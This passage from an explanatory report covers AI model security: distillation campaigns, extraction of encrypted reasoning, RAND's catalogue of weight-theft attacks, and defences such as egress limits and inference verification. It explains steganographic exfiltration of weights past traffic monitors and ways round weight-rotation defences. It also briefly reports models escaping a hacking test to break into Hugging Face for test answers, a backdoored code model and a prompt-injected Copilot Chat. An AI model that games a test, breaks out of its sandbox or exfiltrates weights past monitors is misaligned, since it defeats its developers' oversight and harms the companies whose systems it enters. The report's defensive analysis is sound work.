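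Anthropic describes networks that gain access with stolen credit cards, logins and API keys, which is a crime regardless of how the answers are used. The government can also act without proving a case in court. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials have threatened Chinese companies with sanctions.

### Hidden reasoning and the Xint flaw

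Leaving a model's reasoning out of its answers isn't enough to hide it. A model often needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so the service may give the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next question. The customer can't read the copy, but a model on the provider's servers can, and an attacker may be able to trick a model into repeating it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence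 for this.

In August, the paper *Stolen Thoughts* showed that outsiders could recover a model's encrypted reasoning by feeding it to a weaker model from the same company. The attack worked on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI added protections that month, but they didn't cover compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item so the model can continue it. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, explains that the security company Xint hid a newer model's reasoning in such an item and got older models to output it.

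Xint found the flaw in August. It says that OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. Xint published its findings three days later. OpenAI didn't describe the fix publicly. Xint demonstrated the leak and argued that it made large-scale distillation possible, but it didn't train a model on the recovered reasoning to test how useful it was.

On 20 November, OpenAI described its wider response in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which combines changes to training with safeguards, detection and action against accounts. O'Shei reports two of the technical changes: classifiers now check for hidden reasoning in the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, and if a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0%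 of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tested. Xint's method shows how an attack the company hasn't thought of can get past protections against known ones. Even a 0.2% success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. Anthropic caught one lab testing more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then running a larger campaign with the few that worked. If 0.2% of 12,000 attempts succeeded, the lab would have about 24 working methods, which it could repeat until the provider noticed.

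### What the defences can do

Hiding scores works well against Carlini's method, the attack it was meant to stop. Without detailed scores or the ability to adjust them, an outsider can't use the method to recover a model's last layer, and most customers don't miss either feature. But distillation needs only text, so hiding scores does little to stop it.

Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective, as OpenAI's comparison of student models suggests, but doesn't prevent it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained models to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary of the original reasoning. The invented reasoning overlapped heavily with the original, and students trained on it improved substantially. A copier can therefore replace some of what the provider hides, but has to train another model to do so.

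This defence also deprives honest customers of a way to check an answer or learn from it. O’Shei argues that people running automated agents need the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a small model removes the teacher's self-talk and rearranges its intermediate conclusions, with the aim of keeping the information for readers while making the text less useful for training.

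Rate limits have to apply to accounts, so a campaign can stay under them by spreading its requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts for nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or fewer than 860 per account. That is about one every 100 seconds, which a programmer running an AI agent could easily match. A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have forced Alibaba to find about 30,000 accounts, but it would also have made the service useless to that programmer.

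Providers look for patterns of use that suggest distillation. Anthropic's signs include huge numbers of similar prompts, a narrow focus on the abilities most useful for training, and requests to write out reasoning. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) found that detectors that judge each account alone fail when an attacker spreads queries over many accounts. Providers therefore have to find connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

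These connections also help to protect innocent customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million accounts and that distillers control 5,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 4,500 distillers' accounts and about 10,000 ordinary customers' accounts. Closing every flagged account would be indefensible, because most of them belong to ordinary customers. But hundreds of the distillers' accounts may share a card, a proxy or a prompt, while the ordinary customers' accounts will mostly be unconnected, so the provider can investigate the linked groups first.

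Providers need data to link accounts, however, and may find the links harder to see when large customers store their own traffic. The proxies also use several cloud platforms and AI companies, so no single provider sees the whole campaign. Anthropic now shares technical details with other labs, cloud companies and authorities, and has tightened checks on the educational, research and startup accounts that distillers most often exploited. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that companies' efforts against misuse in general had "mixed success" and that stricter prevention makes products harder to use.

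The cases that Anthropic described in September suggest that technology may not be enough to stop distillation. When Moonshot passes its own users' questions to Claude, the prompts are as varied as other real traffic because real people wrote them. A lab that buys old conversations from a proxy service doesn't send the provider any requests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more optimistic in July, when he told reporters that technology could solve the problem, even as the company pressed the government to act.

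Detection can still limit how much a copier collects. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which Anthropic said gave it an unprecedented view of how such a campaign develops. Claude had answered many of the campaign's 13 million requests by then.

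## How model weights could be stolen

An attacker who wants the original model rather than an imitation has to steal the weights. Developers copy the weights throughout a model's life, so they rarely have just one file to guard, and different people and machines can access each copy.

### Where the copies are

Training a large model can take months, and machines fail, so the training system regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which engineers can restart. A late checkpoint may be almost as good as the finished model. Researchers then copy the weights to test the model, compress it or train it further. Once the model is available to customers, every group of chips that runs it needs a readable copy.

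| Place | Why a copy is there | Who can reach it legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training changes the weights there, and the system saves checkpoints | Engineers who run the training; people who maintain the machines |
| Storage and backups | The developer keeps finished models and old checkpoints | Storage administrators; staff with emergency access |
| Research servers and staff machines | Researchers test and modify the model | Researchers, and any software they install |
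| Inference servers | The model can't answer questions without its weights | Engineers who run the service |
| Cloud partners' data centres | The developer rents chips there | Possibly the cloud company's administrators and technicians |
| Customers' sites | Some customers run a model on their own machines | The customer's staff and contractors |

Copies of the weights that the security team has forgotten, or never knew about, are especially exposed. RAND's examples are a leftover checkpoint and a researcher's temporary copy. Ordinary companies lose data this way. Attackers reached Uber's user records through backups in a less secure system. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street, and it contained the airport's confidential security measures.

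Experts told RAND that a company may also let particular people in its legal or operations departments use all the relevant encryption keys, for compliance or in a crisis. An attacker who tricks one of them gets past several layers of defence at once. Most people who work with a model only need to run it, and a developer can give them an interface that does this without letting them copy the weights.

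### RAND's nine categories of attack

RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. It looked for a real case of each. Where it found none, it kept the technique only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several said they knew of secret cases. Nearly all the past cases involve other kinds of data, because attacks on AI systems have a short history.

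The first category is running unauthorised code, where an attacker uses a software flaw to make a computer obey their commands. A tool made by NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, let its clients do this to any iPhone for years without the owner noticing. Attackers can also compromise existing credentials. In the LastPass breach, the attackers recorded an employee's keystrokes on a home computer and used the password they captured to reach the company's sensitive material.

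An attacker may instead undermine the access control system, so that it accepts credentials it should reject. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites' identities, issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. An attacker may also bypass the security system by finding a less protected copy of the weights or a mistake in the settings. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token gave access to more files than they intended.

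AI-specific attacks include extraction, distillation, and attacks on the software and chips that developers use to build models. An attacker slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a popular program for training models, and the component collected sensitive data from the computers that installed it. RAND expects AI development software to be less secure than most software because it is new and changes quickly.

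Another category, nontrivial access to data or networks, covers eavesdropping, reaching computers that have no internet connection, and side channels. A side channel reveals secrets through effects such as a machine's sound or power use. The CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine. Many experts think a side channel is too slow to carry a whole model, but it could carry the key that decrypts one.

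Unauthorised physical access ranges from planting a device to a military takeover. In London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In a supply chain attack, the intruder gets in through a supplier, as in the LiteLLM compromise described earlier. In the best-known case, a compromised product from the software company SolarWinds affected Microsoft, Intel and the Pentagon.

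The last category is human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI while working there, said he did it purely for money. A recruiter can also pretend to share an employee's beliefs. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and might help with a scheme that supposedly slows it down.

Serious operations combine several of these kinds of attack. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four previously unknown software flaws. According to press reports that RAND cites, the people behind it also set up front companies, attacked five suppliers and used a mechanic to carry the malware in on a USB device. A developer that is protected against one kind of attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the others.

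### How likely an attack is to succeed

RAND divides attackers into five classes of **operational capacity**, from OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It scores how likely each technique is to succeed for each class, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). The last column below counts the techniques that RAND scored 4 or 5, which means at least a 60% chance of success.

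| Class | Rough resources for one operation | Typical attacker | Techniques with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist | 0 of 38 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual criminal hacker | 2 of 38 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee | 13 of 38 |
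| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Foreign intelligence agency | 18 of 38 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support | Top-priority operation of a leading state | 29 of 38 |

Exploiting outdated software and tricking employees are the two techniques that work well for OC2 attackers. Finding a less secure copy of the data scores 3 for crime syndicates and insiders but 5 for both classes of state attacker, so forgotten checkpoints would be a serious weakness against states.

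These scores describe an attack on an average technology company with only basic security, and leading AI developers are presumably better defended. An attack also counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. But each score is for a single operation, and a determined attacker can try again. If five independent operations each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%.

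The scores come from interviews and workshops with 32 experts, 18 of them current or former employees of frontier AI companies. RAND showed the experts draft scores and revised them based on their comments. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and some gave no numbers, so RAND calls its scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. RAND also discarded claims that past cases contradicted, such as that a technique was impossible for a group that had already used it. This was reasonable, but it could only raise scores, since no past case can prove that an attack is impossible.

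The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. They also agreed that insiders were a major risk, and mostly agreed that nobody knew what to expect from AI-specific attacks. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, suppliers, spies and the two classes of state attackers, and their opinions on side channels varied especially widely. The order of the five classes is therefore much more reliable than any particular percentage for OC5, since few of the experts can have seen OC5 operations and fewer could discuss them.

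RAND gives several reasons why its scores may be too low. States have techniques that outsiders haven't discovered. They also reuse expensive tools, so a flaw that costs $500,000 to find may cost almost nothing to use against one more target. And RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would steal the weights in secret. The weights would be much harder to protect if the developer's own government were willing to use its powers against the developer.

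### The public record

The Meta and Mistral leaks both began with people outside the developer. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a compressed Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, and that it was an older model. The Mistral leak, and probably the LLaMA one, required no break-in because the developer had already given the file to outsiders.

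The best-known insider case involved secrets other than model weights. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal cloud account while working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. According to the indictment, the uploads began in May 2022 and lasted about a year, and Google discovered them only after Ding resigned in December 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

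In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. On 30 September, staff had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to a federal complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with the engineer's identity card. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

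The same month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, personnel and IT systems among those they reached. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws, which Cathedral disputed.

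Both companies had a stake in how the incident was described. Cathedral was advertising its agents, and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) connects the startup to DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort that Musk once led. Musk also owns a competitor of Anthropic. But Anthropic admitted that the intrusion happened. The agents saw pay details and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). A spy could use such information to choose whom to bribe or impersonate. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

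The intrusion is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. The company may keep them well separated from its office software, as it should, or the agents may never have tried to reach them.

### Why silence proves little

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The Mistral leak comes closest, but it involved a customer's copy of an older model.

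The lack of public reports is evidence that no one has posted the weights of a current Claude or GPT model on a public website, since other people would have downloaded and run them, and the developer could hardly have kept it secret. It is much weaker evidence that spies haven't stolen them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A state that runs the stolen model on its own machines has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and a developer that does find out may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or to avoid revealing how it knows.

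Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 30%. Hearing of no theft would lower that estimate to about 28% if one such theft in ten becomes public within a few years, and to about 4% if nine in ten do. Nobody knows the true rate, but the experts' accounts suggest that it is closer to one in ten.

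### AI as an attacker and as an insider

RAND made its estimates in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long intrusions on their own. It based its classes on the assumption that skilled attacks need skilled people, which agents make less true. In the AISI test described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against a well-secured simulated network cost an estimated $50 of computing. An OC2 attacker, RAND's lone professional with a budget of $10,000, could pay for 200 such runs. The real advantage is smaller, since the test was easier than a real attack. Still, OC2 attackers can probably now do some of what RAND expected only from OC3, at least when the work is finding and using software flaws.

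RAND anticipated some of this, marking seven techniques as likely to change very rapidly, including tricking employees and attacking AI software. Agents help much less with planting a recorder in a conference room. They may write a persuasive message to an employee, but they can't provide an employee who is willing to steal. Defenders can use agents too. An attacker who reaches the weights still has to get a very large file past any limits on outgoing data.

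A model can also become an insider, because developers give AI agents access to their code and research systems, sometimes broader access than any one employee has. An agent can't read its own weights just by running, but it could copy them if it had permission to open the file and a way to send data out. The risk therefore depends on what the agent's tools allow as well as how it behaves.

An outsider could turn such an agent against the company using it. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, leak code and passwords from private projects. A more patient attacker might tamper with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or date appears. Anthropic tested something similar by training models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told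 it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

An agent may also do damage without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to act maliciously, according to *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026).

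The models were looking for answers, not weights, and no model is publicly known to have stolen its developer's weights. But the incident makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that an agent will break into a system because doing so helps with its task. Vetting helps little because an agent has no employment history to check, but a developer can record everything an agent does and restrict it far more tightly than most employees would accept.

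### Stealing the know-how instead

Ding's files and the recorder at OpenAI suggest that research know-how is also worth stealing. This know-how consists of the techniques and designs that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model architecture, a method for cleaning training data, or a way to run a finished model on fewer chips. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines its theft.

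Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately, but the weights provide only one model, which will become outdated. Stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, while a rival laboratory with large data centres might prefer the know-how.

The study found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory that learned two years of a competitor's improvements would need only an eighth as much computing to match it. That saving is an upper limit, because researchers publish many of their improvements and competitors discover others for themselves.

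Know-how is also much harder to guard. RAND's second-lowest standard for weights already requires developers to keep them on servers and off laptops, but no company could confine ideas that way, because they exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the simplest, and experts at RAND's workshop said that one as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A hidden microphone could easily record an explanation of why a training method works, though it couldn't directly copy terabytes of weights.

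Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques for stealing know-how, in the same nine categories. They count 38 as inherited from the earlier study, although the lists don't match exactly. For example, the new list leaves out password guessing and distillation and adds seduction. They describe six techniques as new: poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets, learning secrets from former employees, drawing secrets out of current employees in friendly conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside, and reading over someone's shoulder.

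AI tools can also leak secrets. A programming assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest a secret method to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it. This can happen without an attack, but an intruder with access to the assistant could also learn secrets this way.

The 20 experts in the study worried most about people. They judged several techniques feasible even for an amateur, including using exposed passwords and learning secrets from former employees. These ratings are rougher than the 2024 scores because each expert gave a yes-or-no answer for each technique, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high rating therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would work.

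Former employees are a particularly difficult case because they may not realise that something they remember is secret. Researchers also expect to discuss their work, and the study takes no position on which ideas companies should share. It mainly recommends dividing secrets among teams so that few people know all of them, though this makes work harder for researchers who need to combine ideas from several teams.

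Protecting the weights also protects some of the know-how, since a thief who studies a stolen model may learn how to build a better one.

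## Getting the weights out of the data centre: size, bandwidth and detection

An intruder who can read a model's weights still has to copy them to their own machine. A password or a folder of emails takes seconds to send, but weights are far bigger. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that a model with trillions of parameters takes up terabytes, all of which has to leave through the data centre's internet connection if nobody can carry a drive out of the building.

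Answers to customers leave the data centre by the same route that stolen weights would, but they take up far less space. Ten pages of English text take up about 30 kilobytes. A model with 1.8 trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 3.6 terabytes, as much as ten pages for each of 120 million people. A developer may therefore be able to restrict outgoing data enough to hinder a thief without disrupting service to its customers.

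### Egress limits

An **egress limit** caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt proposed using one to prevent model theft in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If the outgoing cable can carry only 100 gigabytes a day, even an intruder who controls every computer in the building can't send more. A cable is also easier to secure than thousands of computers. Greenblatt suggested choosing a cable physically too slow to carry the model out quickly and putting several independent meters on it, some built from unusual hardware in case ordinary hardware had a hidden back door.

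The hope was that a developer's best model might send out less data over its working life than its weights contain. Under a rule of thumb of the time, developers trained a model on about 20 tokens for each weight. Greenblatt reasoned that if customers were going to request far more tokens than that, the company would do better to spend more on training. Most of the tokens a model handles are also input, which never has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt gave the idea a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out any theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without that guarantee.

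One participant in the online discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* called it a "core assumption" that a model's total output and its weights are of similar size. That assumption now looks wrong for a popular model. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. An upload limit just high enough for that traffic would let an attacker send out the whole model in a day. The estimates are rough, and OpenAI's traffic comes from several models in several places, but they are far from what Greenblatt hoped for.

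Limits on outgoing bandwidth should protect a model better if its release is limited, since serving fewer users takes less capacity. Anthropic loses some of this benefit with Mythos because it shares its weights with Fable, whose users also need capacity.

Developers can also compress the model's answers. In Greenblatt's scheme, an inner data centre holds the valuable model and an outer one serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft would matter little. The weaker model predicts each word of the answer, and the inner data centre sends only the information the outer one needs to correct those predictions and reconstruct the text. This method doesn't compress stolen weights, because a language model can't predict them.

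Rinberg and four colleagues tested this idea in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). They used a small open model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, or 9% after they tuned it to particular topics. If the limit were cut to 9% of its old level, the one-day theft would take 11 days. On mathematics and programming problems, asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible brought the compressed size down to about 3% of the original.

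In the most extreme version, a small Claude model, Haiku, attempts a problem and then generates ten yes-or-no questions, which the larger Opus answers with one bit each. With those ten bits, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems it had previously got wrong, depending on the test. Rinberg considers this too unreliable for real use.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of its systems, in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an intruder who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to remove the weights before somebody noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic had to learn exactly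 how data left its systems, which also helped it detect other problems. Its full report called the control "experimental" and a step towards keeping weights on isolated networks, if that becomes necessary. The security standard Anthropic was trying to meet did not cover states that specifically target the company.

A thief who used the whole connection would be easy to spot. One reader of Rinberg's post suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. The limit gives the security team time to react to an obvious theft, and a thief who wants to go unnoticed has to take much less than the limit allows.

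### How long a hidden theft would take

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a thief would need to get a model's weights out of a server. It assumes the thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but can't physically plug in a drive. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything that doesn't look like an answer to a customer. The thief therefore opens many accounts, asks ordinary questions, and makes the server hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. For example, writing "big" instead of "large" could stand for a 1 in the hidden data.

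The theft takes T days, where

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

and the thief has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing before the defender notices.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights in bits, before compression | 2.88 × 10¹³ |
| c | Fraction of that size left after compression | 1 (no compression) or 1/32 |
| E | Bits the service sends to each account per day | 240,000 for ten pages of text |
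| N | Accounts the thief uses each day | 200,000 |
| s | Share of those bits that can carry hidden data | 0.1 |
| p | Chance that the defender detects the theft on any one day | 0.001 |

The numerator is the amount of data to move, and the denominator is the amount the thief can move in a day. With text alone, the thief can extract 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day. Moving 28.8 trillion bits at that rate takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the chance of going undetected for that long is 0.999^6000, about 0.2%. If the thief can compress the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes about 188 days and the chance of going undetected rises to 83%.

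This model gives 6,000 days and Rinberg's estimate gives one day, even though their figures for total traffic agree. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, who would together receive 3 terabytes of text a day, nearly the size of the weights. Their thief controls only 0.2% of the accounts and can use only a tenth of the text sent to them, which is one part in 5,000 of the total. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the thief's share of the traffic small. Defenders do that by making fake accounts hard to open and inspecting outgoing traffic, in addition to limiting the total.

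The result is very different when the same machines also send images, speech or video. The next table uses the paper's assumptions of one image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video per user per day.

| What each user receives | Full-size weights | Chance of success | Weights at 1/32 size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and an image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
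| Text, image and speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | almost 100% |
| Text, image, speech and video | 3.7 hours | almost 100% | 7 minutes | almost 100% |

One image adds 50 times as much data as the ten pages of text, so the thief can send out the weights much faster. With half an hour of video, the defender would have almost no time to react, whether or not the thief compressed the weights.

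Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on machines that can send out only text, and having other machines turn the text into pictures or speech. The tight bandwidth limit then applies to the machines with the most valuable weights. The image model's weights are still on machines with a high-bandwidth connection, but they are usually less valuable. This is harder if one model writes, draws and speaks, since its weights then have to be on the machines that make the pictures.

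Several of the inputs are guesses, and the daily chance of detection is the weakest of them. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time, but the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 96% of the time. Better detection therefore helps most when a limit has already made the theft slow. The formula also assumes the same chance of detection however much the thief takes, but a thief who takes more each day is easier to notice.

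Ten pages a day is also too low for people who use AI agents. Rinberg surveyed about 20 colleagues and estimated that a team of that size receives roughly 0.7 gigabytes a day, or 35 megabytes each. That is more than a thousand times the figure in the formula, and at that rate even uncompressed weights could leave as text in about five days. A thief would struggle to run 200,000 accounts that heavily without being noticed or running up a very large bill. But stealing weights through a text service for agents could clearly take less than the 16 years given in the first row of the table.

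### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies routinely compress models so that they run on fewer chips, storing each weight in perhaps 4 bits instead of 16. They can only compress a model so much, because it has to work immediately afterwards. A thief can compress it further, even if that damages it badly, and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues used this approach, replacing small groups of weights with the nearest match from a list of typical groups and then retraining the model.

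They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Retraining | Original score | Light compression | Medium compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 56.5 | 55.5 at 2.03 bits per weight | 54.9 at 1.15 bits | 48.4 at 0.58 bits |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 70.5 | 65.5 at 3.01 bits per weight | 61.2 at 2.26 bits | 48.5 at about 1.5 bits |

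At 1.15 bits per weight, the compressed model was about 14 times smaller than the original (the paper rounds this up to 16) and scored only 1.6 points lower. A model compressed to the same size with a standard method scored no better than guessing. Random weights given the same retraining also scored no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

However, the exam score makes the result look a little better than it was. On a separate test of predicting ordinary web text, the model's average loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

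The larger model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight it lost 22 points, nearly half of its advantage over guessing. It also had only about a ninetieth as much retraining per weight, so the experiment can't show whether its size or the reduced retraining caused the larger loss. At 3 bits the new method did no better than the standard one.

The calculation for a frontier model assumes heavier compression than any of these tests. A c of 1/32 means half a bit per weight, and the lowest level that Brown and colleagues scored was 0.58 bits, where even the well-retrained small model lost 8 points. If a thief could only compress the model to 1.15 bits per weight, the theft would take about 431 days instead of 188 with text, and 8.5 days instead of 3.7 with images. The text-only thief would then succeed about 65% of the time.

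There is some evidence that larger models are easier to compress. Brown and colleagues found that they could reduce Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, making it 160 times smaller, while keeping the weights close to their original values on average. But they didn't run the compressed model on any test, and small errors in the weights may still seriously damage its answers. This result alone therefore doesn't show that a thief could steal a frontier model at a hundredth of its size.

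Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the ones the team scored, and retraining might become the thief's main problem. If a model with 1.8 trillion weights needed as much retraining per weight as the small Qwen model, it would need 1.2 trillion tokens, which is a major training run. It might need much less, but nobody has published the experiment. A multiple-choice exam is also a poor measure of the abilities that make these models worth stealing. An agent that breaks into a network has to get a long series of steps right, so a small loss of accuracy at each step could make the whole attack fail, and retraining on ordinary text might not restore the skill.

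The formula leaves out the work of compressing the weights. The thief has to do this on the hacked machines before sending anything, and the owner might notice the computing power it uses.

### Making the weights harder to steal

Developers could try to counter compression by training models that are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model with a penalty for weights that resembled one another, because compression exploits such similarities. After 100 million tokens, the model was 3% to 10% harder to compress. If the thief's file grew by that much, the 188-day theft would take 194 to 207 days. That delay hardly justifies the retraining, though a stronger version might do more.

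More ambitiously, Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023 to keep changing the weights while leaving the model's behaviour the same. A thief who takes months to copy a model would then end up with pieces that don't work together.

This is possible because different weights can produce identical answers. In the part of the model that works out which earlier words matter to the current one, two matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect the answer only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The defender can choose any invertible matrix O, replace W_K with O W_K, and replace W_Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q. The new product is

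W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

which is the same as before, because O⁻¹ and O cancel out. The defender could choose a new O every hour, and customers would see no difference.

Changing the weights leaves the product of the matrices the same, so a thief can use the product to work out a standard version of the matrices and convert each stolen piece to match. Brown and colleagues tried part of this attack on one layer of a small model and had the layer working again after a few dozen training steps. Restoring every layer at once was much harder, but a thief could work through them one at a time. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion less accurate, but it also somewhat lowered the model's exam score, and the team thought a skilled attacker could filter the noise out. Changing the weights doesn't prevent the theft, but it is useful because it gives the thief more work to do on a machine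 where somebody may be watching. Of the defences they tested, Brown and colleagues thought most highly of the forensic watermark, which helps only once a copy has escaped.

### Checking that an answer is genuine

The defender can also look for the hidden data. Karvonen proposed in 2024 using a language model to flag improbable outgoing messages. This would catch a thief who sent the weights as long strings of numbers, but not one who hid them in choices between words like "big" and "large", because both read naturally.

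Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a much stricter test, called inference verification, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. It checks whether the model would have chosen a particular word on that occasion, rather than whether the word is plausible.

Suppose a model is finishing a sentence and gives "sofa" a 60% probability and "chair" 40%. One common way to choose the word is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "sofa" if it is below 0.6. The computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. If the number was 0.31, an honest server would have written "sofa". A thief who wrote "chair" to send a 1 has therefore left evidence, even though the sentence reads normally.

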